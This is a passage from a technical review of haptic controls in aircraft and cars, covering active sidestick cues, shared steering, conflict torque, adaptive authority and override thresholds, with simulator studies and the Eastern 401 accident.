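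Automation can also intervene while the pilot is flying by hand. In an A320 with all its sensors working, software modifies the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope. This is the range of speeds, manoeuvring loads and angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) within which the aircraft can fly safely. Van Baelen and colleagues note that the pilot gets no feedback through the stick when the software modifies a command. If a failure removes the protection against stalling, the stick feels the same as before.

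An active sidestick can make such limits perceptible. An ordinary stick behaves roughly like a spring:

*F* = *k*(*x* − *x*₀)

Here *F* is the force the pilot must apply, *x* is the stick's position, *x*₀ is its neutral position and *k* is its stiffness. Most cues either change one of these terms or add a force to the total.

Aircraft have long used mechanical stick shakers, which vibrate the stick rapidly, to warn of a stall. Qi and colleagues note that an active stick can start with a light tremble and strengthen it as the stall margin shrinks.

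A tick is a single short pulse. In Van Baelen and colleagues' first design, it marked the moment the aircraft left the safe part of its envelope. Pilots in an earlier trial had asked for such a signal because they could not tell from gradual stiffening when the protections became active.

Stiffening increases *k* in the direction of the limit, so each further degree of movement takes more force. The pilot can feel which direction the limit is in and roughly how close it is.

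Moving the neutral position changes *x*₀. If the pilot relaxes, the stick moves to the position that would bring the aircraft back to safety. This method comes closest to back-driving, because the stick conveys a command as well as a warning. The stick pusher is a related but older and cruder device. On the F-104 fighter, it pushed the stick forward to prevent a stall.

### Soft stops and hard stops

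A soft stop is a sudden increase in resistance at one position, which the pilot can push through. A hard stop resists so strongly that the pilot cannot move the stick past it. Suppose a stick moves 15 degrees and needs 2 newtons per degree, with a stop at 10 degrees. The pilot needs 20 newtons to reach the stop. If it is a soft stop that adds 15 newtons, the pilot needs 35 newtons to push past it and 45 newtons to reach the end of the stick's travel. If it is a hard stop, the pilot cannot use the last 5 degrees.

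A soft stop leaves the final authority with the pilot, who must push harder to move past it, while a hard stop gives that authority to the computer. Qi and colleagues recommend avoiding hard stops unless absolutely necessary, because a pilot may need the extra movement in an emergency. For example, a helicopter pilot about to hit the ground might sensibly choose to overload the gearbox.

Many limits do not correspond to a fixed stick position. AIN's *DLR tests haptic sidestick controls* (2009) reports that DLR used a computer to monitor a helicopter's engine torque, rate of descent and the bending load on its rotor mast, and to convert the limits on these into limits on stick movement. The stop therefore moves during the flight. Jeram tested a soft stop on a Black Hawk helicopter, with resistance and vibration increasing as the rotor blades approached a stall. Qi and colleagues cite such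 trials as evidence that active controls can work reliably in real flight.

The flight control software also has to match the feel of the stick. If a pilot pushes through a soft stop but the aircraft's computers still enforce the limit, the stick moves further without any response from the aircraft, and its feel suggests control that the pilot does not have.

### Three experiments on envelope protection

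Van Baelen and colleagues tested three combinations of these cues on a simulated aircraft similar to an A320. Pilots liked the cues, but most measurements showed no benefit.

Eleven Airbus pilots tested the first design, which combined ticks, a shaker, stiffening and a moving neutral position. They flew approaches with windshear or with ice building up on the wings, with and without the cues. The cues made no significant difference to performance, safety margins or workload, although the pilots said they were more aware of the situation. The researchers suggest that the sample was too small and the pilots too varied to show an effect. They also point out that pilots naturally stay away from the limits, which leaves little for a warning to improve.

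The second design used only vibrations. Some pilots had found the direction of the original tick unclear, so the researchers gave it a sawtooth shape, with force that rises and falls at different rates, to indicate which way to correct. It repeated every second while the aircraft was outside the safe envelope and grew stronger the further out it went. Twenty-four private and light-aircraft pilots each had to recover from windshear in eight runs, four with the vibrations and four without. Half started with the vibrations. The pilots lost an average of 286 metres of height with the vibrations and 294 without, which was not a significant difference. The researchers recommended using such vibrations in training because pilots who started with them seemed to learn faster, although the statistical tests did not confirm this.

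In the third design, the stick stiffened near a limit and moved towards the input that would bring the aircraft back. On the first run, pilots with this guidance lost an average of 316 metres of altitude, compared with 394 for a group with no cues and 400 for pilots given vibrations. The main safety measure combined how far and for how long the aircraft exceeded its maximum angle of attack. On this measure, the guided pilots did significantly better than those given vibrations (p < 0.005), but their advantage over pilots with no cues was not significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.1). With practice, the group with no cues eventually reached a similar level of safety.

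After four runs, the researchers switched the guidance off. The pilots who had been using it immediately did worse and said that information was missing. The researchers connect this with the guidance hypothesis from motor learning research, which holds that people come to rely on guidance given during practice and perform worse without it. The researchers conclude that an aircraft with force guidance should provide it all the time, and suggest a visual or spoken warning if it fails.

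In describing this work, Qi and colleagues call the ticks effective and say the changing forces significantly improve awareness, but the awareness ratings did not change significantly in the experiments. All the participants also knew about the cues and expected emergencies, so the experiments could not show whether an unexpected force would startle a pilot.

### Vibration for unexpected mode changes

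The evidence for touch is better for simpler tasks, such as alerting a pilot to a change. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, tested this with uncommanded mode changes, in which cockpit automation switches modes without the pilot's instruction. The autothrottle's change to RETARD on flight 1951 was also an uncommanded mode change.

Ohio State News' *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* describes a simulator study in which a third of the pilots received only visual cues, a third received the information as vibrations from a small device on the wrist, and the rest received both. The pilots with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while the others noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the device responded about a second sooner to most events. For one event they took about two seconds, compared with five for the pilots with only visual cues.

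The vibration did not interfere with visual tasks or become less effective during them. However, pilots sometimes missed it while using the same arm for something else, such as moving the controls, which is a drawback in a warning meant for someone flying by hand.

Unlike a force on the stick, a wrist vibration gives the pilot nothing to push against. The pilot also has to look at a display to find out which mode has changed, and then work out what that means. A vibration might have drawn the flight 1951 crew's attention to the word RETARD, but they would still have had to realise that the mode was wrong for that stage of the flight.

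### Upsets and obstacles

Two simulator comparisons found larger benefits in emergencies. In one, Gulfstream's design team compared an active sidestick with a traditional control yoke. Qi and colleagues report that the ten pilots who took part had never flown with a sidestick. The team found no significant difference in climbing or steep turns, but pilots using the active stick recovered from abnormal attitudes an average of six seconds faster.

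Six seconds is a long time in an upset, and the pilots' inexperience with sidesticks should have favoured the yoke. But the company was testing a control for its own aircraft, with only ten pilots. The two controls also differed in shape, so showing how much of the gain came from the motors would have required a comparison with a passive sidestick.

The biggest effect comes from a helicopter experiment at DLR. In *Design of a haptic obstacle avoidance for low-speed helicopter operations*, Walko and Müllhäuser used repeated short pulses on an active sidestick to warn of nearby obstacles. Pilots could recognise the direction of most pulses to within about 15 degrees. When the researchers moved obstacles towards a hovering helicopter in one test, the pulses reduced collisions from 84% of trials to fewer than 4%. Each of the five pilots independently estimated that the system could prevent 75%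 of accidents of this kind.

The 84% comes from a test that brought the obstacle to the helicopter, so it is not a real accident rate. The result still shows that pilots could act on the pulses quickly and in the right direction. But the conference version, *Design of a haptic obstacle avoidance for low speed helicopter operations*, describes the pulses as disruptive and reports that they lowered the helicopter's handling qualities by roughly one level, from Level 1 to Level 2. A pilot might accept that for the few seconds before a collision but not during an hour of work near trees.

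Pulses do not suit every hazard. DLR also tested cues for vortex ring state, in which a helicopter descending quickly at low forward speed loses lift in its own recirculating air. Qi and colleagues report that a gradually increasing force reduced the pilots' workload and improved their control of the descent, while ticks on the stick increased workload and were less effective. This may be because avoiding an obstacle calls for a sudden movement, while a descent needs continuous adjustment.

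### When the sensors are wrong

In a cable-operated aircraft, part of the force on the column comes from the air pushing on the control surfaces. An active stick instead calculates its forces from sensor readings, so a wrong reading can produce a smooth, firm and convincing force in the wrong direction. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, faulty angle-of-attack data led the automation to push the nose down repeatedly.

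Qi and colleagues warn that stick forces based on invalid or partial data could lead pilots to believe the aircraft still has a protection it has lost. They propose changing the stick's behaviour when the flight computers lose sensors or protections, and letting pilots switch the stick to the passive feel that takes over when its motors fail. This passive feel gives pilots less information but avoids giving them false information.

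The fallback works only if the system or the crew detects that the data are bad. On flight 1951, the altimeter system classed −8 feet as a valid reading and reported no error, so an automatic fallback that waited for a fault signal would not have triggered. A manual fallback would have required the crew to connect an odd altimeter reading with the autothrottle's behavior.

Air France 447 raises the same difficulty. Van Baelen and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to give pilots better information about the aircraft's protections, and a force-feedback stick could have shown that the stall protection was lost. But their design uses airspeed to trigger the stick shaker, and the accident began when blocked probes gave unreliable airspeed readings. During that time, the shaker could have given a false warning or failed to give a real one.

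Switching to passive feel also has a drawback if pilots perform worse as soon as they lose familiar guidance. A sensor failure would remove the guidance just when the pilots had to diagnose a fault and fly an aircraft with fewer protections. Crews would need a clear announcement of the change and regular practice without the guidance forces.

The possibility of bad data also strengthens the case for soft stops. A false soft stop makes a correct input harder, but a pilot who trusts the other instruments can still push through it, whereas a hard stop would prevent the input.

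## Human and automation steering through one wheel

In haptic shared control of a car, the driver and a motor steer together through one wheel, whereas an aircraft stick that stiffens near a limit leaves the flying to the pilot. How much the driver and the motor each steer depends on mechanics that designers can calculate and tune.

### From lane position to motor torque

A shared steering system repeats a cycle many times a second. Sensors measure the car's position and heading relative to the lane. Software chooses a path, calculates the wheel angle that would follow it, and sets the motor's torque to reduce the difference between that angle and the actual one. The wheel turns under the combined torque of the motor, the driver's hands and the tyres, and the next cycle starts from the car's new position.

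Automation can calculate the preferred angle in several ways. The simulator in Griffiths and Gillespie's *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005) found the point on the centreline nearest the car, moved 10 metres further along the road and pointed the front wheels there. Griffiths and Gillespie took this method from a model of how people steer because they expected it to oppose the driver less. The software in Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues' *Who's the Boss?* (2020) planned six seconds ahead, around any obstacles it had detected, and replaced the plan every 0.3 seconds. Each new plan took the current wheel angle into account, so a driver who had started to pass an obstacle on one side influenced the next plan.

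Some systems apply force only near a boundary. Abbink and colleagues contrast these repulsive forces, which grow as the operator nears a forbidden region, with guiding forces, which pull the operator back towards a preferred path. A driver in the middle of the lane feels nothing from a boundary force, but feels a guiding force whenever the wheel leaves the preferred angle. Most of the steering experiments use guiding forces.

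### The equation of motion and the virtual spring

Three torques act on the wheel: the driver's (*τ*ₕ), the automation's (*τ*ₐ) and the road's (*τ*ᵣ), which comes from the tyres and usually tends to straighten the wheel. If the hands, wheel and motor turn together as one body, then

*Jα* + *Bω* = *τ*ₕ + *τ*ₐ + *τ*ᵣ

Here *J* is the combined inertia, *α* the wheel's angular acceleration, *B* the damping and *ω* the wheel's angular speed. When the wheel is still, the left side is zero and the three torques balance.

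*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2020) uses a fuller model that treats the wheel, shaft and motor as separate bodies, with a slightly springy torque sensor between the wheel and the shaft. When the wheel is not accelerating, the torque on this sensor equals the driver's torque. The automation thus measures the driver's effort through the same shaft that carries the motor's torque to the driver's hands.

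The simplest useful controller imitates a spring, as an active sidestick does, with the automation's preferred angle *θ*ₐ as the neutral position:

*τ*ₐ = *K*ₐ(*θ*ₐ − *θ*)

The wheel's actual angle is *θ*, and *K*ₐ is the stiffness of this virtual spring. Griffiths and Gillespie set the stiffness to 1.2 newton-metres per radian and capped the torque at 0.82 newton-metres, so the pull stopped growing at about 39 degrees (0.68 radians). On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, the maximum torque produces a force of about 4.3 newtons at the rim, the weight of a 440-gram object, so almost any driver can overcome it.

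### Authority as relative stiffness

The driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring. Suppose a driver wants the wheel at an angle *θ*ₕ and holds it there with stiffness *K*ₕ. If the road torque is zero and the motor is below its cap, the wheel settles where the two springs balance:

*θ* = (*K*ₕ*θ*ₕ + *K*ₐ*θ*ₐ) / (*K*ₕ + *K*ₐ)

This is an average of the two preferred angles, weighted by stiffness. The table applies it to an automation with Griffiths and Gillespie's stiffness of 1.2 and a preferred angle of 0 degrees.

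| Driver's stiffness (Nm/rad) | Driver aims at | Wheel settles at | Torque each applies against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 20° | 15° | 0.31 Nm |
| 1.2 | 20° | 10° | 0.21 Nm |
| 1.2 | 30° | 15° | 0.31 Nm |
| 3.6 | 27° | 20° | 0.42 Nm |

In this model, authority is relative stiffness, and neither party has a fixed amount of it. A driver three times as stiff as the automation gets three-quarters of the intended turn, while one who only matches its stiffness gets half. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) defines authority in nearly the same way, as the relation between the driver's impedance and the automation's. Impedance is resistance to movement, and it includes damping as well as stiffness. Drivers raise their impedance by gripping harder and tensing opposing muscles in the arm, and lower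 it by relaxing.

Real drivers also watch the road, and one who sees the car turning too little will aim for a larger angle, as in the table's last row, and so still reach 20 degrees. The guidance then adds effort and perhaps a short delay, which matters little in a gentle lane change but a lot in a swerve.

The cap on the motor's torque preserves more of the driver's authority in large movements. If a driver with a stiffness of 3.6 aimed at 90 degrees, the wheel would reach 67.5 degrees without the cap and 77 degrees with the motor's torque capped at 0.82 newton-metres.

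A plain spring also pulls equally hard however long a disagreement lasts. Bhardwaj and colleagues added a term that adds up the difference between the preferred and actual angles over time, so the motor's torque grew while the driver held the wheel away from the preferred angle. The term helps the automation correct for a steady side wind, but it also makes a long disagreement more tiring than a short one. They reset it to zero once the wheel had stayed at the preferred angle for five consecutive samples.

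In the first and third rows of the table, the wheel settles at the same angle with the same torque, although one driver holds it firmly and aims at 20 degrees and the other holds it loosely and aims at 30. For this reason, Izadi and colleagues argue that force sensors are not enough to determine a driver's intention when the driver and the automation are both acting on the wheel. A pilot on a linked column has similar difficulty working out a colleague's input.

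### Conflict torque

When the driver and the automation push in opposite directions, the part of each torque that cancels the other is the conflict torque. If the driver applies 0.5 newton-metres to the left and the motor applies 0.3 to the right, the conflict torque is 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 turns the wheel left. If both push the same way, the conflict torque is zero. Smisek, Mugge and colleagues (2017), in *Haptic guidance on demand*, measure disagreement this way, taking the smaller of the two opposing forces at each moment and averaging it over the task.

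For the two springs, with no road torque and the motor below its cap, the conflict torque is

*K*ₕ*K*ₐ / (*K*ₕ + *K*ₐ) × |*θ*ₕ − *θ*ₐ|

The first factor grows when either the driver or the automation stiffens. The second is the gap between the steering angles they prefer, and when that gap is zero there is no conflict, however stiff the motor is. A designer can therefore reduce conflict by softening the guidance, which also makes it less helpful, or by bringing the automation's path closer to the driver's.

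Even on an empty road, many drivers cut curves, so their path differs from that of a system that follows the centreline. In a left-hand bend, the driver drifts towards the inside and the motor pulls back towards the middle, although both are going the same way. Smisek and colleagues suggest that this is why people in their experiment resisted strong guidance even when it was working correctly.

A mismatched path can also make the guidance feel stronger than it is. In *Haptic Guidance, Interaction Between the Guidance Model and Tuning*, van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2015) tested individualised guidance in a driving experiment and found that changing the path model also changed the apparent authority of the automation. They had expected to design the guidance and then set the strength of its forces separately. One explanation, based on the formula, is that a driver who meets 0.3 newton-metres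 of resistance cannot tell from that push alone whether the motor is stiff or its preferred angle is far away.

### Four design choices

In *Four design choices for haptic shared control* (2017), van Paassen, Boink and colleagues separate settings that a single spring combines.

The human-compatible reference is the path and wheel angles that the automation treats as correct. These should resemble what a person would do, including where that person would cut a curve. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite work by Mars and colleagues in which building a driver model into the controller reduced conflicts.

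The strength of feedback determines how much the automation corrects once the car has left the reference path. A high value brings the car back quickly after a gust, but it also produces a stronger correction when the driver has left the path on purpose.

The motor supplies some of the torque needed to follow the reference path without waiting for an error, and the level of support sets how much. On the approach to a bend, the software already has a rough estimate of the torque the bend will require.

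The level of authority is the stiffness with which the motor holds the wheel at the resulting angle. It determines how hard a driver has to push to steer differently.

Separating support from authority lets the system supply most of the steering torque and still be easy to overrule. Suppose a bend needs the wheel at 20 degrees, and holding it there takes 0.6 newton-metres against the tyres. With full support, the motor supplies all 0.6, and the driver can rest both hands lightly on the wheel. If the driver prefers 25 degrees and the authority is 1.2 newton-metres per radian, the motor resists the extra 5 degrees with only about 0.1 newton-metres. A plain spring produces torque only after the wheel has left the system's preferred angle, so it must be stiffer to give more help, which also makes it harder to overrule.

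With full support, if the software wrongly predicts a bend, the motor still applies the 0.6 newton-metres, even at low stiffness. The driver has to notice and hold the wheel straight.

*Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) tested this framework, first with a computer model of the driver and then with people in a simulator. In the model, the level of support contributed most to how well driver and automation steered together. In the simulator, drivers accepted the system more as the level of support rose, up to a value of 1. Torque conflict fell by 70% and steering effort by 81%, and drivers kept closer to the intended path.

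Effort fell partly because the motor supplied torque in bends that the driver would otherwise have supplied. The greater acceptance and lower conflict are more informative, because they suggest that drivers object less to a motor that does a lot of steering than to one that steers differently from them. These results concern guidance through curves, so they give no reason to expect the same acceptance when the reference is wrong.

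The framework also addresses an old complaint about how designers choose the strength of the forces. Abbink and colleagues wrote that none of the fixed-guidance user studies they reviewed explained how the experimenters had made this choice, and that most seemed to have used trial and error. Huijsing and colleagues still describe tuning as often heuristic.

### What guidance did for eleven drivers

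Griffiths and Gillespie's finding that guided drivers hit more obstacles comes from three experiments. Nine men and two women, aged 20 to 63, steered a simulated car with one hand at a constant 15 miles per hour. They had to follow a yellow centreline for nearly five minutes at a time. Thirty obstacles, each 1.4 metres wide, stood on that line. The automation had no information about the obstacles, and the researchers told the drivers that they alone were responsible for avoiding them.

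Every driver completed each experiment once with guidance and once without. In the first experiment, they only drove. In the second, the screen stayed blank unless they pressed a key, which showed the road for one second. The number of presses measured how much they needed to see. In the third, they also had to identify which of three speakers had played a tone.

| Experiment | Lane error, without → with guidance | Obstacles hit out of 330, without → with | Other result, without → with |
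|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 0.68 → 0.47 m | 2 → 10 | None |
| Driving with glimpses | 1.41 → 0.83 m | 6 → 21 | Share of time viewing the road: 57% → 40% |
| Driving and locating tones | 0.82 → 0.50 m | 12 → 15 | Reaction time: 564 → 545 milliseconds |

The obstacle counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper's tables, which differ slightly from those in its text. Lane error is the root-mean-square distance from the centreline, a kind of average that gives large deviations extra weight.

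Guidance reduced lane error by 30%, 41% and 38%, all statistically significant. With guidance, adding the tone task made lane-keeping only 6% worse, which could have been chance. But guided drivers who could see only in glimpses still strayed further than unguided drivers who could see the whole time.

The evidence for faster reactions is weaker. Reactions were 18 milliseconds faster with guidance, accuracy hardly changed, and the statistical test treated more than 2,300 responses from eleven people as if they were independent. Near obstacles, reactions were 10 milliseconds slower with guidance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

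The improvement in lane error was also measured only on stretches of road where driver and automation had the same goal. Griffiths and Gillespie discarded the data from two seconds before each obstacle to one second after it, because a driver is supposed to leave the centreline to avoid an obstacle. With 30 obstacles in about 300 seconds, that removed roughly 30% of the drive.

The collisions happened where the drivers and the guidance had different goals, and the increase from 2 to 10 was significant. Griffiths and Gillespie point out that the guidance always steered toward the obstacles and would have hit every one if the drivers had not intervened. Even with guidance, drivers avoided 97% of the obstacles in the first experiment.

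They also write that the loss disappeared when drivers had a restricted view or a second task, but their numbers support this only for the second task. With the restricted view, collisions rose from 6 to 21, the largest increase of the three conditions. One statistical test found that increase significant (p = 0.046) and another did not (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence either way, but it doesn't suggest that the loss disappeared.

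Lack of strength cannot explain the collisions, because the motor never pulled harder than 0.82 newton-metres. Drivers may have steered as they usually would to swerve, but the motor's resistance made the swerve smaller, as the two-spring model predicts. Or they may have paid less attention because the car mostly stayed on the line without their help. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Weaker guidance would help with the swerve but might do little for attention.

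### Curves, lane changes and avoidable obstacles

Later studies, also in simulators, gave the automation more realistic tasks. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises three of them. In Mulder, Abbink and Boer's *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012), drivers with shared control drove more safely and with less steering activity than drivers steering manually. They also stayed involved in the task because they kept steering. Keeping drivers involved is a more useful result than better lane-keeping alone, which a fully automatic system could deliver without anyone steering.

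Mulder and Abbink (2011) compared correct guidance with faulty guidance. When drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact, they hit 15.2% of obstacles with shared control and 21.2% without it. Drivers hit more obstacles with Griffiths and Gillespie's guidance, so whether guidance helps in a swerve seems to depend largely on whether the automation has detected the obstacle.

Drivers routinely have good reason to steer against a lane-keeping system when they change lanes. Tsoi, Mulder and Abbink (2010) found that drivers had to apply more torque to start a lane change with the system engaged. Lane-keeping during the manoeuvre still improved, and drivers said they felt comfortable and in control. Drivers evidently tolerate some conflict torque when it is brief and they know the reason for it.

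### Changing authority while driving

Any fixed stiffness is a compromise, because soft guidance does little against a gust and firm guidance is hard to override. If the driver and the automation act as fixed springs of equal stiffness, the wheel settles at the average of their steering angles, which can be dangerous. For example, if the driver steers toward 20 degrees left to avoid an obstacle and the automation steers toward 20 degrees right, the wheel settles at zero and the car drives into the obstacle. In a simulation by Izadi and colleagues, opposing commands with fixed settings cancelled out and left the wheel almost straight.

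To address this, they let the automation vary its stiffness. The controller tried to minimise disagreement while keeping the total torque above the minimum needed for a safe manoeuvre. When the driver and automation steered the same way, the controller roughly matched the driver's stiffness. When they steered opposite ways, it reduced its stiffness and let the driver decide. Raising the minimum torque produced more conflict.

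Izadi and Ghasemi extended the idea to situations in which the automation should take authority from the driver. Their controller weighs how far the wheel is from the driver's preferred angle, how far it is from the automation's, and how much torque the shaft carries between driver and automation. It softens in one mode to yield to the driver, and stiffens in another when the driver's steering is not enough to avoid an obstacle.

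Both studies are simulations without human drivers, and Izadi and colleagues assume that the automation knows the driver's intention and stiffness. A real car would have to estimate them and decide which mode applies, even though a driver swerving around something the sensors missed may apply the same torque as a driver making a mistake.

Luo, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *A Workload Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Scheme for Semi-Autonomous Driving*, tested an adaptive design with people. Participants steered a simulated military vehicle while looking for threats in a stream of images. The system multiplied the automation's torque by an assistance level that depended on three measurements:

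- Workload, which the system estimated from four seconds of eye movements. Assistance was lowest at moderate workload and rose when the driver had too much or too little to do.
- The driver's torque. Small inputs left assistance high, on the assumption that some were accidental. Stronger inputs reduced it.
- Attention to the road. Assistance rose when the driver looked at the other task.

Twelve people drove with this adaptive scheme and with fixed full assistance. They applied about 0.3 newton-metres of torque with the adaptive scheme, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 with fixed assistance. Their lane error fell from 0.36 to 0.28 metres when the images came quickly and from 0.26 to 0.21 when they came slowly. They also reported lower workload and more trust, but were no better at spotting threats.

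The comparison cannot show that adapting to workload caused these gains. In the simulator, the automation followed a line one metre to the side of the true centre to imitate a positioning error, so fixed full assistance constantly pulled drivers towards that line. The adaptive scheme could cut assistance to a tenth of that level. Luo and colleagues did not test constant weak guidance, which might have produced much of the same improvement.

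The workload estimate was also right only about two-thirds of the time when choosing between moderate and high, where guessing would be right half the time. These errors matter because, at the highest workload setting, the assistance stays near its full level however hard the driver pushes. A driver wrongly classified as overloaded can still push against the motor, but doing so barely reduces the assistance.

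Other systems stop sharing control when the driver turns the wheel hard enough. In one condition of *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026), the automation's authority dropped to zero when driver torque exceeded 0.2 newton-metres. Every row of the worked example has a higher torque than that.

### Tightening the grip

Smisek and colleagues object that most adaptive systems decide who is in control without asking the person. In adaptable systems, by contrast, the human initiates the change. Smisek and colleagues propose using grip force to do this, because people naturally stiffen their arms and squeeze harder when a task gets difficult. Squeezing takes almost no time and needs no separate button.

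But a tighter grip could mean that the driver wants either more guidance or less. A driver hit by a gust squeezes the wheel because steering has become harder, and would welcome stronger guidance. If the car is following the wrong lane line, however, the driver squeezes to resist the guidance and needs it to weaken.

A simplified version of their equation shows why no single stiffness suits both cases. Take a moment when the target is at the control's neutral position:

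*e* = (*G* + *KD*) / (*S* + *K*)

Smisek and colleagues used a gust torque of 0.1 newton-metres, an error of 0.3 radians in the automation's path, and guidance stiffnesses of 0.5 and 5 newton-metres per radian. Assume that the stiffness of the person's arm and their corrections by eye together contribute 1 newton-metre per radian. Strengthening the guidance from 0.5 to 5 would then reduce the tracking error caused by the gust from 3.8 degrees to 1, but raise the error caused by the false path from 5.7 degrees to 14.3.

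In the experiment, eight employees of the European Space Agency used a motorised handle to keep a dot on a winding track. Squeezing the handle strengthened the guidance in one version and weakened it in the other. The experiment compared both versions with no guidance, fixed weak guidance and fixed strong guidance.

Guidance that strengthened when participants squeezed the wheel worked best during gusts, and guidance that weakened when they squeezed worked best when the automation followed a false path. During gusts, the strengthening version stayed strong, while the weakening version lost about 1 newton-metre per radian of stiffness when participants could have used the help. With a false path, the weakening version lost about 2 newton-metres per radian, and participants needed 4.8 newtons less steering force than with fixed strong guidance. The strengthening version showed no measurable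 drop in stiffness on the false path.

The version that weakened under grip was also more comfortable in ordinary tracking. Participants could relax and receive strong guidance. With the other version, they had to keep squeezing to get strong guidance, and their grip force was about 5 newtons higher on average.

Weak fixed guidance did better than either adaptive version when the path was false. Participants strayed less from the track and had less conflict with the guidance. They also gripped less hard than with the version that weakened in response to grip. But weak fixed guidance helped less during gusts and in ordinary tracking, so whether to adapt authority depends on how often the guidance is right.

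Before each trial, participants learned what squeezing would do and which disturbance to expect, and they practised the combination for a minute. The experiment therefore left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a driver on a road does not know in advance whether the next jolt will come from the wind or the steering system, and may squeeze before working it out.

If a car has to assign one meaning to a tighter grip, treating it as a signal for the automation to yield looks safer. A driver who actually wanted help would lose some assistance but could make up for it with effort. Treating the grip as a request for help risks stiffening faulty guidance just as the driver tries to overrule it. Smisek and colleagues suggest that their system could serve as a quick manual override when automation malfunctions, but only the version that weakens its guidance as the grip tightens suits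 that purpose.

Adaptive authority also brings back the problem of modes. With fixed guidance, a driver learns within minutes how hard the wheel pushes back. If the stiffness changes with gaze or estimated workload, the same push can move the car different distances, and the driver may not know why. Jafari, Zafar and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Enabling human–robot teaming through haptic feedback*, report that specialists they consulted wanted adaptive force cues to be legible and non-coercive, partly to reduce such confusion. Their review found little standard guidance for these systems and few reproducible evaluation methods.

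## How an override is detected and what the automation does next

Under haptic shared control, a driver can gradually overpower the motor. Many systems also have an override threshold, which is the force, movement or duration of human input at which the automation yields. Designers have to choose that threshold and what the automation does afterwards. A poor choice of either can leave a person fighting the automation, or believing it is still in control when it is not.

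### The rule in six steps

A computer checks for an override many times a second. For a steering system, the rule runs roughly as follows.

1. Measure the input. The torque sensor in the steering shaft shows how hard the driver is turning the wheel, but the reading is exact only in steady conditions, as Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura note in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*.

2. Compare it with a threshold. Below the threshold, the automation carries on steering.

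3. Require a duration. The torque has to stay above the threshold for a set hold time. If it drops below, the timer returns to zero.

4. Yield. The automation stops steering or reduces its torque, either at once or over a second or so. An abrupt release can cause a lurch, as it did for the helicopter instructors in Sampaio's simulator.

5. Announce the change. A lamp, tone or vibration shows the driver that the automation has yielded and, ideally, what is still on.

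6. Stay off, resume or fade back in. A system that resumes needs a pause or a second, lower threshold. Without one, a torque hovering around the threshold would switch the assistance on and off several times a second.

### Choosing a threshold and a hold time

In this example with invented numbers, a lane-centring system yields when the driver applies a torque of at least 3 newton-metres for 0.3 seconds. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that takes a force of about 16 newtons at the rim. A pothole then jolts the wheel, and the sensor reads 5 newton-metres for 0.1 seconds. The jolt is strong enough but too short, so the system ignores it.

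Later, at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the driver applies the same 5 newton-metres of torque to the wheel to swerve around an object. The system again waits 0.3 seconds, and the car travels 9 metres before the automation yields. Cutting the hold time to 0.05 seconds reduces that distance to 1.5 metres, but the pothole then switches off the automated steering.

| Rule | 5 Nm jolt lasting 0.1 s | 5 Nm swerve at 30 m/s |
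|---|---|---|
| 3 Nm held for 0.3 s | Ignored | Yields after 9 m |
| 3 Nm held for 0.05 s | Switches the steering off | Yields after 1.5 m |
| 6 Nm, no hold time | Ignored | Never yields |
| Torque × time reaches 0.9 Nm·s | Ignored (0.5 Nm·s) | Yields after 5.4 m |

The last rule adds up the torque over time, so a harder push triggers an override sooner. A swerve that applies 9 newton-metres would trigger one in 0.1 seconds, after the car has travelled 3 metres. But a hand resting on the wheel and applying 0.3 newton-metres would also trigger one after 3 seconds, unless the software ignores small torques.

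The distances in the table are for a driver who reaches 5 newton-metres instantly. If the torque instead rises by 10 newton-metres each second, it takes 0.3 seconds to reach the threshold of 3 newton-metres, and the automation yields after 18 metres under the first rule. A driver who steers left and then quickly right passes through zero torque, which resets the timer in the middle of the manoeuvre.

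How much the wait matters depends on what the motor does in the meantime. If the motor resists like a soft spring, the driver can turn the wheel long before the system yields. *Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* (Shoji, Nakade and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the steering manufacturer JTEKT, explains that more capable automation controls the wheel's angle tightly and treats the driver's push as a disturbance to correct. In such a car, the driver may get little response during those 9 metres.

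### Buttons, brakes, switches and force

Detecting an override from force on the control requires no separate action, so a driver can swerve without first thinking about the automation. But a torque reading does not show why the torque rose, and the person may not know that a threshold exists or whether they have crossed it.

Pressing a button clearly signals the intention to override. But a button takes time to find, and Sampaio's pilots thought pressing one was not the most intuitive reaction to an imminent collision. Aircraft designers shorten the search by putting the autopilot disconnect button on the control itself. Buttons also need protection against accidental presses, such as requiring a double press, and this makes them slower to use.

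The brake pedal is quick and familiar, so it works well for overriding cruise control. It gives less information about steering, because a driver who brakes wants the car to slow down but may not be ready to steer it.

A switch that cuts power to a motor can stop the automation until someone moves the switch back. It is usually further from the hands, and the person has to know which switch to use. It may also disable functions the person still needs.

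Most vehicles have several of these triggers, and different triggers often leave different functions running. The aircraft accidents below show how a trigger's rule can prevent a pilot from overriding the automation as intended, even when the pilot is using the right control.

### Eastern 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was circling near Miami at 2,000 feet while its crew investigated a landing-gear light that had not come on. The autopilot was holding the altitude, but the aircraft then descended gradually into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

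According to a 1973 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a pilot could change the aircraft's pitch by pressing on the control column without disconnecting the autopilot. A force of about 15 pounds (67 newtons) also switched off altitude hold, so the autopilot stayed engaged but no longer kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet. The captain may have leaned on the column as he turned to speak to the flight engineer.

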